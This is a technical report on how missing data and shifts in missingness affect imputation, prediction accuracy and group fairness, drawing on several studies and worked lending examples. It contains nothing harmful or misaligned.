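The weighting was tested on eight datasets, with about 30% of the values in up to four columns deleted by a missing-at-random (MAR) rule. The imputers were linear models, random forests and neural networks. Compared with the same imputers without weights, weighting reduced the root mean squared error (RMSE) by 3% on average. It reduced the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the distribution of the completed columns is from the true one, by 7%. RMSE improved in 20 of the 24 combinations of dataset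 and imputer, and the Wasserstein distance improved in 23.

These gains are modest and sometimes don't improve the final prediction. When XGBoost classified images of letters from their measured features, the best and worst ways of handling missing values differed in accuracy by only 0.3%. Weighting can also make results worse, particularly with neural networks, because relying on a few heavily weighted rows makes the fit less stable.

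The weights also correct only for the missingness pattern in the table used to compute them. Suppose the pattern in the milder example reverses after deployment, so that X₂ is missing in 90% of rows where X₁ is 0 or 1 and in 10% of the others. The weighted line then has an error of 2.89 on the missing values, compared with 0.74 for the unweighted line.

### When a correct imputer is enough

In these examples, an imputer that fits the curve X₂ = X₁² avoids the problem because the curve is correct for every row. Shannon and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under MAR, the best estimate of a hidden value, E[X_i | x_obs], is the same function whether or not the value is visible. If the imputer's model class contains that function, the weighted and unweighted fits both converge to it as the data grow. This helps explain why weighting improved RMSE less for random forests and neural networks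 than for linear models. The function also depends only on P(X), so it remains correct after an ignorable shift.

This holds only with enough observed data in the range where values must be filled in. *How to rank imputation methods?* (2025) points out that, even under stricter versions of MAR, the visible columns can have completely different distributions in different missingness patterns. Näf, Scornet and Josse (2024), in *What is a good imputation under MAR missingness?*, give an example in which X₁ equals X₂ plus noise. X₂ is centred on 0 in rows where X₁ is visible and on 5 in rows where it is missing, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The correct fills for X₁ are therefore centred on 5. A linear imputer produces these fills because the true relationship is linear and the imputer can extrapolate, but a random forest imputer produces fills centred on about 2.

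The forest fails because it estimates X₁ from the training rows most like the new one, and almost none of those have X₂ near 5. Overlap holds in theory, since a normal distribution has no upper limit, but X₂ exceeds 5 in only about one visible row in 3.5 million. A developer cannot tell from the visible rows alone whether to expect this failure or the line's failure on the squares. Näf and colleagues want an imputer that draws from the full distribution of plausible values, captures nonlinear relationships and copes with shifts in the visible columns, but they call finding one an open problem.

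A developer can also go wrong by training on too few available patterns. In another example from Näf and colleagues, three independent columns are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A random third of the rows lack X₁. In the remaining rows, X₂ is missing with probability 1 − X₁, so rows with a high X₁ are more likely to be complete. The data are MAR because X₁ is observed whenever it affects whether X₂ is missing. Yet X₁ averages 2/3 in the complete rows and 1/2 in the rows where it is missing, so an imputer trained only on complete rows fills in values of X₁ that are too high on average.

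The remedy is to include the rows that lack X₂, in which X₁ averages 1/3. The two patterns are equally common, so X₁ averages 1/2 across both, which is correct. Näf and colleagues prove that pooling every row in which a column is observed gives the right distribution under MAR, provided there is overlap, the imputer handles one column at a time, and the other columns already have correct fills. Pooling can fail if the imputer fills several columns jointly.

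The example also shows a gap in the derivation by Shannon and colleagues. Their full formula compares rows in which the same other columns are missing. They assume that under MAR, X₁ has the same distribution in such rows whether or not it is observed, which is false in this example. However, their algorithm omits that comparison, and the assumption holds in their main simulations because missingness there depended only on fully observed columns.

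### Why no imputer anticipates a new MNAR mechanism

An imputer that is perfect for the source can still be wrong in the target if missingness there depends on the hidden values. In an invented example, half of the applicants of a certain age and debt earn $20,000 and half earn $50,000. In the source, incomes are left blank at random, so filling in $35,000 minimizes the expected squared error. In the target, the low earners leave income blank 40% of the time and the high earners 10% of the time. Four out of five blanks belong to low earners, so the hidden incomes average $26,000, but the imputer still fills in $35,000.

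The error arises because the rule linking income to missing values has changed, and the source data contain no information about the new rule. More source data would therefore lead to the same imputed values, and weighting would not help because these applicants all have the same observed values. An imputer fitted to the source could be right in the target only by luck, or if its developer knew in advance how the rule would change.

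If the source data are already MNAR, the imputer may be biased from the start. Shannon and colleagues simulated this by making missingness depend on a column and then removing that column from the table. As the dependence grew, their method gradually lost its RMSE advantage over the unweighted imputer. This comparison shows only how the two imputers performed relative to each other, and neither had access to the removed column.

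### When a fill changes its meaning

The predictor can make errors even if the imputer fills every gap exactly as before. If the predictor uses a constant fill value as a marker for "missing", it learns what that marker predicts from the source data.

Suppose a lender fills blank incomes with the training median, $40,000. Most blanks come from a broker who serves low earners, and 30% of the applicants with a blank repay. Very few applicants report exactly $40,000, but 70% of those who earn about that much repay. A flexible predictor learns to predict a 30% chance of repayment at exactly $40,000 and a 70% chance at $39,000 or $41,000. If the broker then starts asking about income, and the remaining blanks come from a random mix of applicants, 65% of whom repay, the predictor still gives them a 30% chance.

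Groenwold's simulation showed that a missingness indicator does not solve this. The indicator lets the predictor distinguish a real income of $40,000 from a blank, but the predictor still learns that a blank means a 30% chance of repayment.

Updating only the imputer can cause a similar error. Suppose the broker's practice stays the same, but incomes rise and the lender replaces the old median with a new one of $45,000. A predictor without an indicator now treats each blank as a real income of $45,000 and predicts at least a 70% chance of repayment, when the true figure is still 30%. The new median summarizes the visible incomes more accurately, but the predictor had learned to recognize blanks by the old one. A lender that changes the imputer therefore needs to refit or at least retest the predictor.

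### Imputing with the outcome

An imputer that uses the outcome can help recover the true relationship between complete rows and outcomes, but the outcome isn't available in deployment. The earlier job example shows one way this causes errors. Half of the applicants have a steady job, and 80% of them repay, compared with 20% of the others. Suppose the job field is missing at random for some applicants. Among past borrowers with a blank, 80% of those who repaid have a steady job, as do 20% of those who defaulted. An imputer that fills each blank with its best estimate enters 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second. Every training row filled with 0.8 repaid, so the fill reveals the outcome. In deployment the imputer has to enter 0.5, a value that never occurred in training.

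Multiple imputation avoids this leak by drawing a 0 or a 1 for each gap with the right probabilities. The completed tables then show the correct repayment rates of 80% and 20%. But suppose, as in the earlier example, that future defaulters skip the question 40% of the time and future repayers 10% of the time. Then only 20% of applicants with a blank repay. An imputer that is based on the completed tables but lacks the outcome draws a steady job for half of these applicants, so the average prediction is 50%. The model overestimates their chance of repaying by 30 percentage points, although nobody's behaviour has changed since training.

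Rockenschaub and colleagues outline a solution for cases in which the outcome affects missingness in the source but missingness in the target is ignorable. The developer first imputes the source data using the outcome, then uses the completed data to fit both the predictor and a second imputer that does not use the outcome. The developer deploys the predictor with the second imputer only. Rockenschaub and colleagues expect the method to find the right predictor given enough data, but they did not test it, and they leave open how errors in the first imputer would affect the second. The method would not fix the example above, because the target's missingness there still depends on the outcome.

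### Which methods held up in simulations

Rockenschaub and colleagues tested how these problems combine. They simulated 100,000 rows with 50 normally distributed covariates and an outcome that depended on them through a wavy, nonlinear function. Half the values were missing in the source data, and 25% or none in the target data. They compared each method with the same method trained on data with the target's missingness, and repeated each experiment ten times.

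Several of the methods used chained equations, which impute one column at a time, here with linear models. One version filled each gap once and gave the predictor the missingness indicators. Another, multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE), drew five values for each gap and left out the indicators. A neural network then made the prediction. The study also included NeuMiss, a neural network that handles missing values and prediction together. *NeuMiss networks* (2020) had tested that design with half of the values missing, under several missingness mechanisms.

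Without a shift, almost all the methods came close to the Bayes predictor when missingness did not depend on the outcome. After a shift, the trained models differed more. MICE with missingness indicators was generally a little less robust than MICE alone. It did especially badly in one of the two MNAR settings, where the missingness pattern carried strong information that changed in the target. MICE alone had performed worse in the source in that setting, but it had not learned to rely on that information.

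NeuMiss performed worst when the target data had no missing values, repeatedly doing worse than a model that always predicts the average outcome. *Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift* (2023) reports a better result for NeuMiss. Its experiments also used simulated data with half of the values missing in training, but NeuMiss came second when the missing rate changed, behind a new method called StableMiss. In one setting with MCAR data, StableMiss reduced NeuMiss's distance from the best possible performance by between 8% and 31%. The difference between the two studies' results suggests that the ranking of methods depends considerably on the details of the simulation.

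The direction of the shift mattered too. On data with 50% missing, MICE and chained equations with indicators did better when trained with 25% missing than with 50%. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that the more complete training data produced a better imputation model. A developer who expects more missing values in deployment might therefore gain little by deleting training values to match, at least with these methods.

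The largest failures occurred when missingness depended on the outcome. Before the shift, NeuMiss and chained equations with missingness indicators beat even the true model for complete data, because the pattern of missing values revealed information about the outcome. After the shift, they often did worse than always predicting the average. MICE with the outcome included was among the worst methods without a shift, but its performance barely changed when one occurred.

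A rough calculation shows how a change in the missing rate alone can do this much damage. Suppose values in each of 50 columns are more likely to be missing when the outcome is high, following a logistic curve with a slope of one per standard deviation of the outcome. A row with an average outcome then has about 25 gaps in the source, where the overall missing rate is 50%, and about 11 in the target, where it is 25%. In the source, 11 gaps would indicate an outcome about 1.3 standard deviations below average. A model that relied only on the number of gaps would make an error of that size on typical target rows, and its squared error would be about 1.7 times that of always guessing the mean.

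For their last test, Rockenschaub and colleagues took 50 covariates, such as the mother's age and the baby's weight, from real American records of births and infant deaths in 1995, and removed the few incomplete records. NeuMiss and their own network, NeuMISE, slightly outperformed the other methods with and without a shift, and chained equations with indicators were the least robust. The researchers still simulated the outcome and the missingness, so the results provide little evidence about how missingness changes in real hospitals.

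### How NeuMISE works

Rockenschaub and colleagues designed NeuMISE to fix the weakness of NeuMiss on rows with few gaps. Both networks start with a row x that has zeros in its gaps, and update an internal version h of the row several times. With m for the indicators, W for a matrix of learned weights and ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry, the updates are:

NeuMiss: h ← (1 − m) ⊙ (Wh) + x

NeuMISE: h ← m ⊙ (Wh) + (1 − m) ⊙ x

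NeuMiss changes the entries for the visible columns and leaves zeros in the gaps, so the final layers must compute the prediction from altered values. NeuMISE keeps the visible values as they are and updates only the gaps. Each update estimates the missing values from the visible ones and the previous estimates, much as chained equations do. Unlike a separate imputer, the network learns these estimates together with the prediction.

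Suppose two columns have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. If one value in a row is 1 and the other is missing, NeuMISE can learn to fill the gap with the expected value, 0.8. If both values are present and equal 1, it passes (1, 1) directly to the final layers. NeuMiss is designed to multiply this complete row by the inverse of the columns' covariance matrix, which gives about (0.56, 0.56). If complete rows were rare in the source data, NeuMiss had few examples from which to learn that transformation.

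In the simulations without outcome-dependent missingness, NeuMISE stayed closest to the Bayes predictor when the missing rate fell from 50% to 25%, and it also did best when the shift left no missing values. It was less reliable when the rate rose from 25% to 50%, because it had to estimate more values than in training. It also performed badly after a shift in outcome-dependent missingness, though less badly than NeuMiss. Its design helps it handle unfamiliar patterns of missing values, but after such a shift the relationship it learned between missingness and outcome no longer holds.

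### Training the imputer for the prediction task

A developer can also train an imputer to produce fills that help the predictor, whether or not they are close to the true values. *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?* (Salvador, Sequeira and Cardoso, 2026) tested this on 36 classification datasets under shifts in missingness. The method starts with the fills from whichever conventional imputer gives the best accuracy on validation data. A neural network, trained with the classifier to reduce classification errors, then adds a small correction to each fill. A penalty keeps the corrected fills close to the original ones.

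The next table compares its accuracy with that of the best conventional imputer in each case, chosen from the mean, the median, an average of similar rows, missForest and TabImpute (a pretrained neural network). Only the missing rate changes between training and test data in the upper half of the table, and only the missingness mechanism changes in the lower half.

| Training → test | Average difference in accuracy (percentage points) | Share of cases in which the task-aware method won |
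|---|---|---|
| 10% → 30% missing | −1.5 | 25% |
| 10% → 50% | +12.4 | 74% |
| 10% → 70% | +8.7 | 67% |
| 30% → 10% | −1.5 | 26% |
| 30% → 50% | +14.3 | 82% |
| 30% → 70% | +10.6 | 82% |
| MCAR → MAR | −1.3 | 24% |
| MCAR → MNAR | +17.8 | 80% |
| MAR → MCAR | −2.5 | 24% |
| MAR → MNAR | +15.4 | 78% |
| MNAR → MCAR | +13.5 | 80% |
| MNAR → MAR | −2.7 | 23% |

The method gained a lot when at least 50% of the test values were missing or when the test data became MNAR. It usually lost slightly when the missing rate fell or changed little, or when the test data were MAR. In a larger set of 98 datasets without shift, its accuracy was 0.4 points below that of the fills it started from. Salvador and colleagues conclude that task-aware imputation helps mainly in difficult conditions. They suggest that it has more room to improve on conventional imputers when the test data are MNAR, but they did not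 test that explanation.

The comparison puts the new task-aware method at a disadvantage, because it uses the conventional imputer with the highest test accuracy in each case, which a developer could not know in advance. But the task-aware method also has an advantage, because during training it hides extra values at random and learns to restore them, which prepares it for rows with more gaps than the source data. The conventional imputers were not trained this way, so some of the gain may come from the extra gaps and not from tailoring the fills to the task. The task-aware method also does not model why values are missing, so its success on MNAR data does not mean that it recovers the hidden values.

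More accurate fills did not reliably lead to more accurate predictions. Salvador and colleagues ranked the imputers by how close their numerical fills were to the true values, and again by the accuracy of the resulting classifier. The rank correlation was only 0.32, where 1 would mean that the two rankings always agreed. It was 0.16 in a companion experiment with complete test data. In that experiment, missForest ranked second for the accuracy of its numerical fills, but filling gaps with the column mean often led to better classification.

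## Can missing data make a model unfair when nothing shifts?

Missing data can make a model unfair even if the missingness mechanism never changes. So if a lender redesigns its form and then notices a gap between groups, that gap may already have existed under the old form.

Suppose the lender in the job example has two groups of applicants who differ only in how often they leave the job field blank. As before, half of each group have a steady job, and 80% of those repay, compared with 20% of the others. In both source and target, the blanks are random within each group, at a rate of 10% in group A and 30% in group B. The best prediction for an applicant with a blank is a 50% chance of repayment, so whether they get a loan depends on the lender's cutoff.

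| Lowest predicted chance the lender accepts | Rate | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (refuses blanks) | True positive | 72% | 56% |
| | False positive | 18% | 14% |
| 40% (approves blanks) | True positive | 82% | 86% |
| | False positive | 28% | 44% |

With the stricter cutoff, the true positive rate gap is 16 points. With the looser one, it is 4 points in the other direction, and the lender approves many more future defaulters in group B than in group A. These differences arise because the lender knows less about group B. A better imputer would not help, since the predictions in both cases are already the best possible with the information the lender has.

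### How unequal gaps become unequal errors

Real tables can have differences this large. In *Fairness without Imputation*, Jeong, Wang and Calmon (2022) examined an American survey of more than 23,000 high school students. The education level of a student's second caregiver was missing for 35.8% of White and Asian students and for 51.0% of Black, Hispanic, Native American and Pacific Islander students. Jeong and colleagues link this difference to single-parent families, so some of the missing entries may have no true value to impute.

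Their Theorem 1 covers an imputer that fills one column with a constant, when values go missing completely at random within each group. Let p₀ and p₁ be the shares of the missing values that belong to groups 0 and 1, and let μ and σ² be the column's mean and variance in each group. If the constant minimises the expected squared error on the missing values, the groups' errors differ by

|(p₁ − p₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)² + σ₀² − σ₁²|

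Suppose two equally large groups have average incomes of $50,000 (A) and $40,000 (B), with a standard deviation of $10,000 in each. Income is missing for 10% of group A and 30% of group B. Three quarters of the missing incomes then belong to group B, so the best constant to impute is $42,500. With income in thousands of dollars, the mean squared error is 156 for group A and 106 for group B, so the imputer is less accurate for the group with fewer missing values.

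In practice, the missing incomes are unknown. Mean imputation would replace each one with the average observed income, $45,625, which is closer to group A's average because more of group A's incomes are observed. The errors are then 119 for group A and 132 for group B. But the imputed incomes are on average $4,375 too low for group A and $5,625 too high for group B. A lender that favours high incomes would therefore be too strict with group A applicants whose incomes are missing and too generous with those in group B, even though group B has the larger error. Comparing imputation errors therefore does not show which group the decisions will hurt.

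Jeong and colleagues suggest imputing missing values separately for each group if the groups' averages differ and doing so is legal and ethical. In the example, this would reduce both errors to 100. It would also lower the value filled in for group B to $40,000, which could cause some of its applicants to be denied a loan.

### Why no imputer suits every model

Unfairness can also arise when a developer and a deployer fill gaps differently. For example, a developer may withhold the training means to protect privacy, leaving the deployer to estimate new ones. Theorem 2 limits the damage when values go missing completely at random within each group:

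difference in deployment ≤ difference in training + K(r₀D₀ + r₁D₁)

The differences are between the groups' average losses, K is the largest possible loss, and r₀ and r₁ are the groups' missing rates. D₀ and D₁ measure how much the distributions of the two imputers' completed rows differ in each group, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

Jeong and colleagues construct a case that reaches this limit, but the limit is very loose for mean imputation. If the fill value changes by even one cent, no row completed with the new value matches a row completed with the old one, so D₀ and D₁ are both 1. With missing rates of 10% and 30%, the theorem would then allow the difference in error rates to grow by 40 percentage points.

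Theorem 3 states that when developers impute missing values before choosing a model, no imputation method ensures that every class of models contains an accurate one that meets a fairness limit. The proof uses a table whose second column is always missing. Everyone in group 0 has a 0 in the first column and a positive outcome, and everyone in group 1 has a 1 and a negative outcome. One class of models predicts a positive outcome when the first column is at or above some cutoff. No model in this class predicts correctly for both groups, and imputation cannot help because it changes only the second column. The other class applies the cutoff to the second column, so imputing 1 for group 0 and 0 for group 1 makes perfect predictions possible.

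The proof therefore relies on a class that could not perform well with any imputer. A small change to the example shows that two classes can also need different imputers when each can perform well with the right one. If one class predicts a positive outcome above a cutoff in the second column and the other predicts it below a cutoff, they need opposite fills. A flexible model that could learn either rule would work with either fill. This agrees with the earlier result that almost any deterministic fill can support the best predictions if the model is flexible enough.

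### What imputation can hide

Feng, Calmon and Wang (2023), in *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values*, studied the information that a model loses when it cannot tell a filled value from a real one. Their Theorem 1 considers a table with a single column of discrete values. Let F be the highest accuracy that any model can reach while keeping its violation of equalized odds within a limit ε. For any ε and any a below 1/3, there is a data distribution for which

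I(M; Y) = −a log a − (1 − a) log(1 − a)

and, whatever the imputer,

F(imputed data) ≤ F(original data) − a

I(M; Y) is the mutual information between missingness and the outcome. It measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and is zero if they are independent.

The proof constructs a table in which the value is missing for everyone with a positive outcome, who make up a share a of the population, and for nobody else. The others have a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. A model that uses the gaps to predict the outcome is always right. Suppose a is 0.2 and the imputer fills every gap with 1. Only a third of the rows with a 1 then have a positive outcome, so the most accurate model predicts a negative outcome for everyone. Its accuracy is 80%, and more data or a different classifier would not improve it.

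In this family of examples, the loss grows with the mutual information. The theorem proves only that such distributions exist, not that this happens in every dataset. It also assumes that the imputer uses the column's ordinary values. A missingness indicator would restore the lost information.

In the proof, the model trained on imputed data loses only accuracy. It still satisfies equalized odds because it makes the same prediction for everyone in both groups. If a positive outcome meant repaying a loan, the model would refuse every creditworthy applicant, and the gap in true positive rates between the groups would be zero.

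### Fair training that keeps missingness visible

Both teams designed methods that let the model use missingness. Jeong and colleagues' Fair MIP Forest trains decision trees that send missing values left or right at each split, as XGBoost can. It chooses the splits of a whole tree together, to minimise

share of wrong predictions + λ × difference between groups

The difference can be in accuracy, false positive rates, false negative rates or equalized odds, and a larger λ gives it more weight. Finding the best tree is slow, so the program limits the search to 60 seconds per tree and combines the trees' predictions by vote.

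Jeong and colleagues compared the forest with three existing fairness methods that need imputed data. They used the high school survey and two common benchmarks: COMPAS, which records whether American defendants reoffended within two years, and Adult, which uses 1994 census data to predict incomes above $50,000. On COMPAS, the forest was more accurate than the other methods at the same difference in false negative rates. On Adult, it tied for best. On the survey, it was more accurate when a larger difference was allowed, but one of the other methods achieved the smallest difference, about one point.

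The gaps in the two benchmarks were artificial, and the missing rates were chosen to make an ordinary model clearly unfair. For example, the number of prior convictions was missing for 40% of Black defendants and 10% of White defendants, so the results do not show how often real gaps cause such unfairness.

Feng and colleagues instead changed the table so that developers could keep using existing fairness methods. Their simplest version fills missing values with 0 and adds missingness indicators. The second version also lets a linear model change each column's coefficient when other columns are missing. The third sorts rows into clusters by missingness pattern, checks that every cluster contains enough people from each group, and trains a fair model on each cluster.

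For nonlinear models, the FairMissBag method trains a fair model on each of several resampled versions of the data, with indicators for missing values, and picks one of the models at random for each prediction. If every model keeps its equalized odds gaps within ε, the randomized predictions do too, because their rates in each group are averages of the models' rates.

With linear models on COMPAS and Adult, these methods did about as well as ordinary imputation when values were MCAR or MAR. When values were MNAR, the indicators and the adjustable coefficients did much better, especially in accuracy. But in the MNAR version of COMPAS, the prior convictions field was missing for 40% of the defendants who reoffended and 10% of those who did not, so the indicator itself helped the model predict reoffending. In Rockenschaub and colleagues' simulations, models that relied on missingness to predict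 the outcome failed badly when the rate of missing values changed.

### When past decisions remove whole rows

Missing rows, like missing cells, can mislead a developer. *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues, 2020) considers a lender whose records include only the applicants it approved. A new model must score every applicant, but the developer can measure its true positive rates only among applicants approved in the past.

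Suppose the new model approves everyone with a steady job. Among applicants who would repay, 80 of every 100 in group A and 50 of every 100 in group B have a steady job, so the true gap in approval rates is 30 points. The old lender approved everyone with a steady job and a random 10% of the others, so its records contain 82 of every 100 such applicants in group A and 55 in group B. The model would approve 80 of the 82 and 50 of the 55, or 98% and 91%, so the measured gap is 7 points.

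Goel and colleagues use causal graphs, in which arrows point from causes to effects, to work out which distributions a developer can recover from such records. In the next table, X stands for the recorded columns, Z for the sensitive attribute and Y for the outcome.

| Basis of past decisions | P(Y given X, Z) | P(X, Z) |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded columns only | Recoverable | Not recoverable |
| Also unrecorded facts that affect the outcome only through X | Recoverable | Not recoverable |
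| Also unrecorded facts that affect the outcome directly | Not recoverable | Not recoverable |

The outcome's distribution is recoverable if the past decision gives no further information about the outcome once X and Z are known. This condition fails if, for example, a judge releases defendants partly because their family came to court, family support reduces reoffending, and the data record neither. Recovery also requires that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. If the lender used a strict cutoff, it has no outcomes for applicants who fell below it.

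P(X, Z) cannot be recovered from these records because the decision depended on X. Some fairness algorithms need this distribution, so their guarantees may not hold for all applicants. A lender could often solve this by keeping the applications it refuses, even though it never learns whether those applicants would have repaid.

Goel and colleagues tested the effect on the Adult dataset. They deleted training rows to which a simple model assigned a low probability of high income, and left the test data complete. They then reweighted the training data to make selection rates more equal across groups. On the test data, selection rates differed by 24 percentage points, compared with 7 when the training data were complete.

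Listwise deletion can create the same problem. Zhang and Long derived bounds on the resulting error in measured fairness, which are covered in the later discussion of guarantees.

### Similar accuracy, different treatment

Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022), in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, tested imputers on training and test patients from the same population, so there was no shift. They describe three ways medical care can produce different gaps in the data for different groups. Some patients have less access to tests. Guidelines may be based on research into other groups, such as studies of heart disease in men. Doctors may also record a test only when they expect an abnormal result.

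Each simulated situation had 10,000 patients in a majority group and 100 in a minority group. The imputers included MICE, both with and without group membership as an extra column. The performance measure was the AUC, the probability that a model gives a random patient with the condition a higher risk than a random patient without it.

When the minority had less access to tests, the two imputers gave similar overall AUCs, but the minority's AUC differed by about 0.1 between them. Including group membership narrowed the gap between the groups in that case, but made the minority's results worse when data were missing because of unsuitable guidelines. A developer who looked only at overall performance would probably have missed both effects, because the minority made up 1% of the patients.

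The same thing happened in data with naturally missing values. Jeanselme and colleagues used the results of 67 laboratory tests to predict which of 36,296 intensive care patients would die within a week of their first day. They assumed the hospital would give priority care to the 30% at highest predicted risk. The overall AUC was 0.742 with MICE and 0.738 when the imputer also used group membership. But including group membership halved the priority given to Black patients and doubled the gap in false negative rates, so the model missed more high-risk Black patients relative to others.

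Black patients had results for an average of 40.9 of the 67 tests and other patients for 40.5, so similar missing rates do not ensure similar treatment. No imputer was fairer for everyone. The one that used group membership had the largest false negative gap by ethnicity and insurance, but the smallest by sex. These comparisons used repeated samples from a single test set, so they do not show how much the gaps would vary if the models were trained on different patients.

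### Is deletion fairer than imputation?

Bhatti and colleagues compared deletion with three simple imputers on COMPAS, Adult and a German credit dataset. They made values missing at a 50% rate in columns related to the sensitive attribute, the outcome or both. In the MAR version, people from the disadvantaged group were more likely to have a missing value.

Deletion was the fairest method on average. The 2025 version of the paper also highlighted cases where mode imputation, which fills every gap with the most common value, was fairer than averaging similar rows. In the 2026 revision, one or the other of these two imputers was the least fair method. When simpler methods were fairer, they were often less accurate.

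Bhatti and colleagues tested the models on complete data, so their experiment includes a missingness shift. This may have favoured deleting incomplete rows. If missingness depends only on group, the complete rows are a random sample of each group and resemble the complete test data. A deployed model that receives incomplete rows would not have this advantage.

Earlier evidence on deletion is also disputed. According to Bhatti and colleagues, *Missing the missing values* (Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues, 2021) found imputation less fair but more accurate than deletion on six datasets with real missing values. But Jeanselme and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Martínez-Plumed's team as evidence that mean imputation is fairer than deletion. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also found that selection rates differed least between the two groups among rows with missing values. Bhatti and colleagues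 object that this does not make those rows fairer, because favourable outcomes may be rare for both groups there.

Researchers also disagree about how much the missingness mechanism matters. In Bhatti and colleagues' revised analysis, it had no significant effect on fairness when averaged over the other choices. Mangussi and five co-authors (2026), in *Exploring the Influence of Missing Data Imputation in Group Fairness Metrics*, concluded that the mechanism, the classifier and the imputer all decisively influenced fairness. They tested six imputers on 13 datasets, with 10% to 60% of values missing under MAR and MNAR mechanisms. The two findings may be compatible, since a mechanism can have large effects in particular cases that cancel out on average. Caton, Malisetty and Haas (2022), in *Impact of Imputation Strategies on Fairness in Machine Learning*, used only MCAR data and, as Bhatti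 and colleagues report, found that an imputer's effect on fairness depended on the classifier. Arif Khan and colleagues made a larger comparison, with and without shift, which this report covers later.

Some apparent gains in fairness come from models that predict badly. Mangussi, Abreu and Lorena, in *A Data-Centric Approach to Missing Data Imputation*, report that only MICE and mean imputation kept the loss in F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate, below 10%. PMIVAE, a neural-network imputer, achieved almost perfect fairness scores but poor classification. A model can get such scores by giving nearly everyone the same answer, as in Feng and colleagues' proof, so a small gap between groups means little unless their true positive rates are acceptable.

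## How can fairness fail while accuracy and the overall missing rate stay the same?

A missingness shift can increase a model's errors on one group and reduce them on another by the same number. Overall accuracy then stays the same, and the overall missing rate can too.

### Rates are averages over missingness patterns

For any model, the selection rate of group a is an average over the missingness patterns m:

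P(selected | a) = Σ P(m | a) × P(selected | m, a)

The first factor is the share of the group's rows that have the pattern. The second is the selection rate among those rows. The true positive rate has the same form, but counts only people with a positive outcome:

P(selected | Y = 1, a) = Σ P(m | Y = 1, a) × P(selected | m, Y = 1, a)

For example, suppose a lender approves 50% of a group's applicants with complete rows and 20% of those with no recorded income. If 10% of the group have no recorded income, the group's selection rate is 47%. If that share rises to 30%, with values going missing at random within the group, the selection rate falls to 41%, even though the model and cutoff are the same.

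If values do not go missing at random within the group, the second factor can change too. For example, when high earners start leaving income blank, the remaining complete rows belong to poorer applicants, and the lender approves fewer of them.

### How errors move between groups

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B are the same size, and half of each group would repay a loan. A credit record shows for certain whether an applicant would repay. For an applicant without a record, the best prediction is a 50% chance of repayment. The lender approves only applicants with a predicted chance above 50%, so it refuses everyone without a record.

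At first, records are missing at random for 10% of each group. The lender then switches to a credit bureau that has records for everyone in group A but only a random 80% of group B.

| | A, before | B, before | A, after | B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing records | 10% | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 90% | 100% | 80% |
| Selection rate | 45% | 45% | 50% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% | 100% | 90% |

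Before and after the switch, 10% of all records are missing and accuracy is 95%, but the true positive rate gap grows from zero to 20 points. The lender's only errors are refusals of people who would have repaid, and these people make up half of the applicants without records. If the number of missing records stays the same, a change in whose records are missing can therefore widen the gap without changing the total number of errors.

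The gap can be larger if one group is small. Suppose group B makes up 10% of applicants and half of its records are missing, compared with 5.6% of group A's. The overall missing rate is still 10% and accuracy is still 95%, but the true positive rate is 94% for group A and 50% for group B.

Better data can also create a gap. If the new bureau has every record for group A but still lacks 10% of group B's, accuracy rises to 97.5% and the gap grows from zero to 10 points. Group B's selection rate stays at 45% if the lender approves everyone above the cutoff. But if the lender can fund only 45% of applicants, as many as it approved before, and chooses at random among those it knows would repay, group B's rate falls to about 43%.

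Even the missing rates within each group can stay the same while fairness fails. Suppose the lender can judge applicants from either their income or their bank balance, and refuses anyone who lacks both. Each value is missing for 10% of each group, both before and after the shift. At first, 5% of each group lack both values, 5% lack only income and 5% lack only the balance, so both true positive rates are 95%. Later, the two values are never missing together in group A and always missing together in group B. The true positive rates become 100% for group A and 90% for group B, while accuracy stays at 97.5%.

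### Why the best prediction does not preserve fairness

In the credit bureau example, the lender's predictions are the best possible both before and after the switch. An ignorable shift preserves those predictions, but it can change how many people in each group have each combination of visible values and missingness pattern. A fairness metric depends on those numbers as well as on the predictions.

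*Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (2020) derives a similar result for a selective school with two groups of applicants that have the same distribution of skill. The school makes the best possible estimate of each applicant's skill, so its estimates are right on average for both groups. It still admits the groups at different rates if its information about one group is less precise, and the disparity grows with the difference in precision.

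Retraining the model can restore equalized odds only by lowering accuracy. Before the switch to the new bureau, the lender satisfied equalized odds with 95% accuracy. Afterwards, no rule for group B can be more than 90% accurate, because the lender must guess the outcomes of a fifth of that group's applicants. To give both groups the same true and false positive rates, the lender would have to deliberately make as many mistakes on group A, which would reduce overall accuracy to 90%.

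*Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (2023) tested the trade-off between accuracy and fairness by deleting 10% of one group's values and 10%, 50% or 70% of the other's, then applying mode imputation. As the second group's missing rate rose, an existing method for training fair models became less able to achieve both. The overall missing rate also rose, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of unequal missingness.

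### When imputed values become wrong for one group

A gap can also open when the missing rate in each group stays the same but different people have missing values. In the lender's original situation, 10% of records are missing in each group. Suppose the record is 1 for an applicant who would repay and 0 for one who would not, and the lender fills each missing value with the average, 0.5. It approves applicants whose recorded or filled value is above 0.5.

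In the target data, group B's future repayers lack a record 15% of the time and its future defaulters 5% of the time. In group A, the rates are reversed. The correct average value to fill in is now 0.75 for group B and 0.25 for group A, but the lender still enters 0.5 and refuses everyone whose record is missing. The true positive rate is 95% for group A and 85% for group B, while overall accuracy is still 95%.

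Jeanselme and colleagues express the error of filling gaps with a group's observed average in terms of how its values go missing. For group g,

average missing value − average observed value = −ρ_g σ_g / √(α_g(1 − α_g))

Here α_g is the share of values observed, σ_g is the standard deviation of all the group's values, and ρ_g is the correlation between a value and whether it is observed. In group B, ρ_g is about −0.17, so the missing values average 0.28 more than the observed ones. A developer can measure α_g but not ρ_g, which depends on the missing values.

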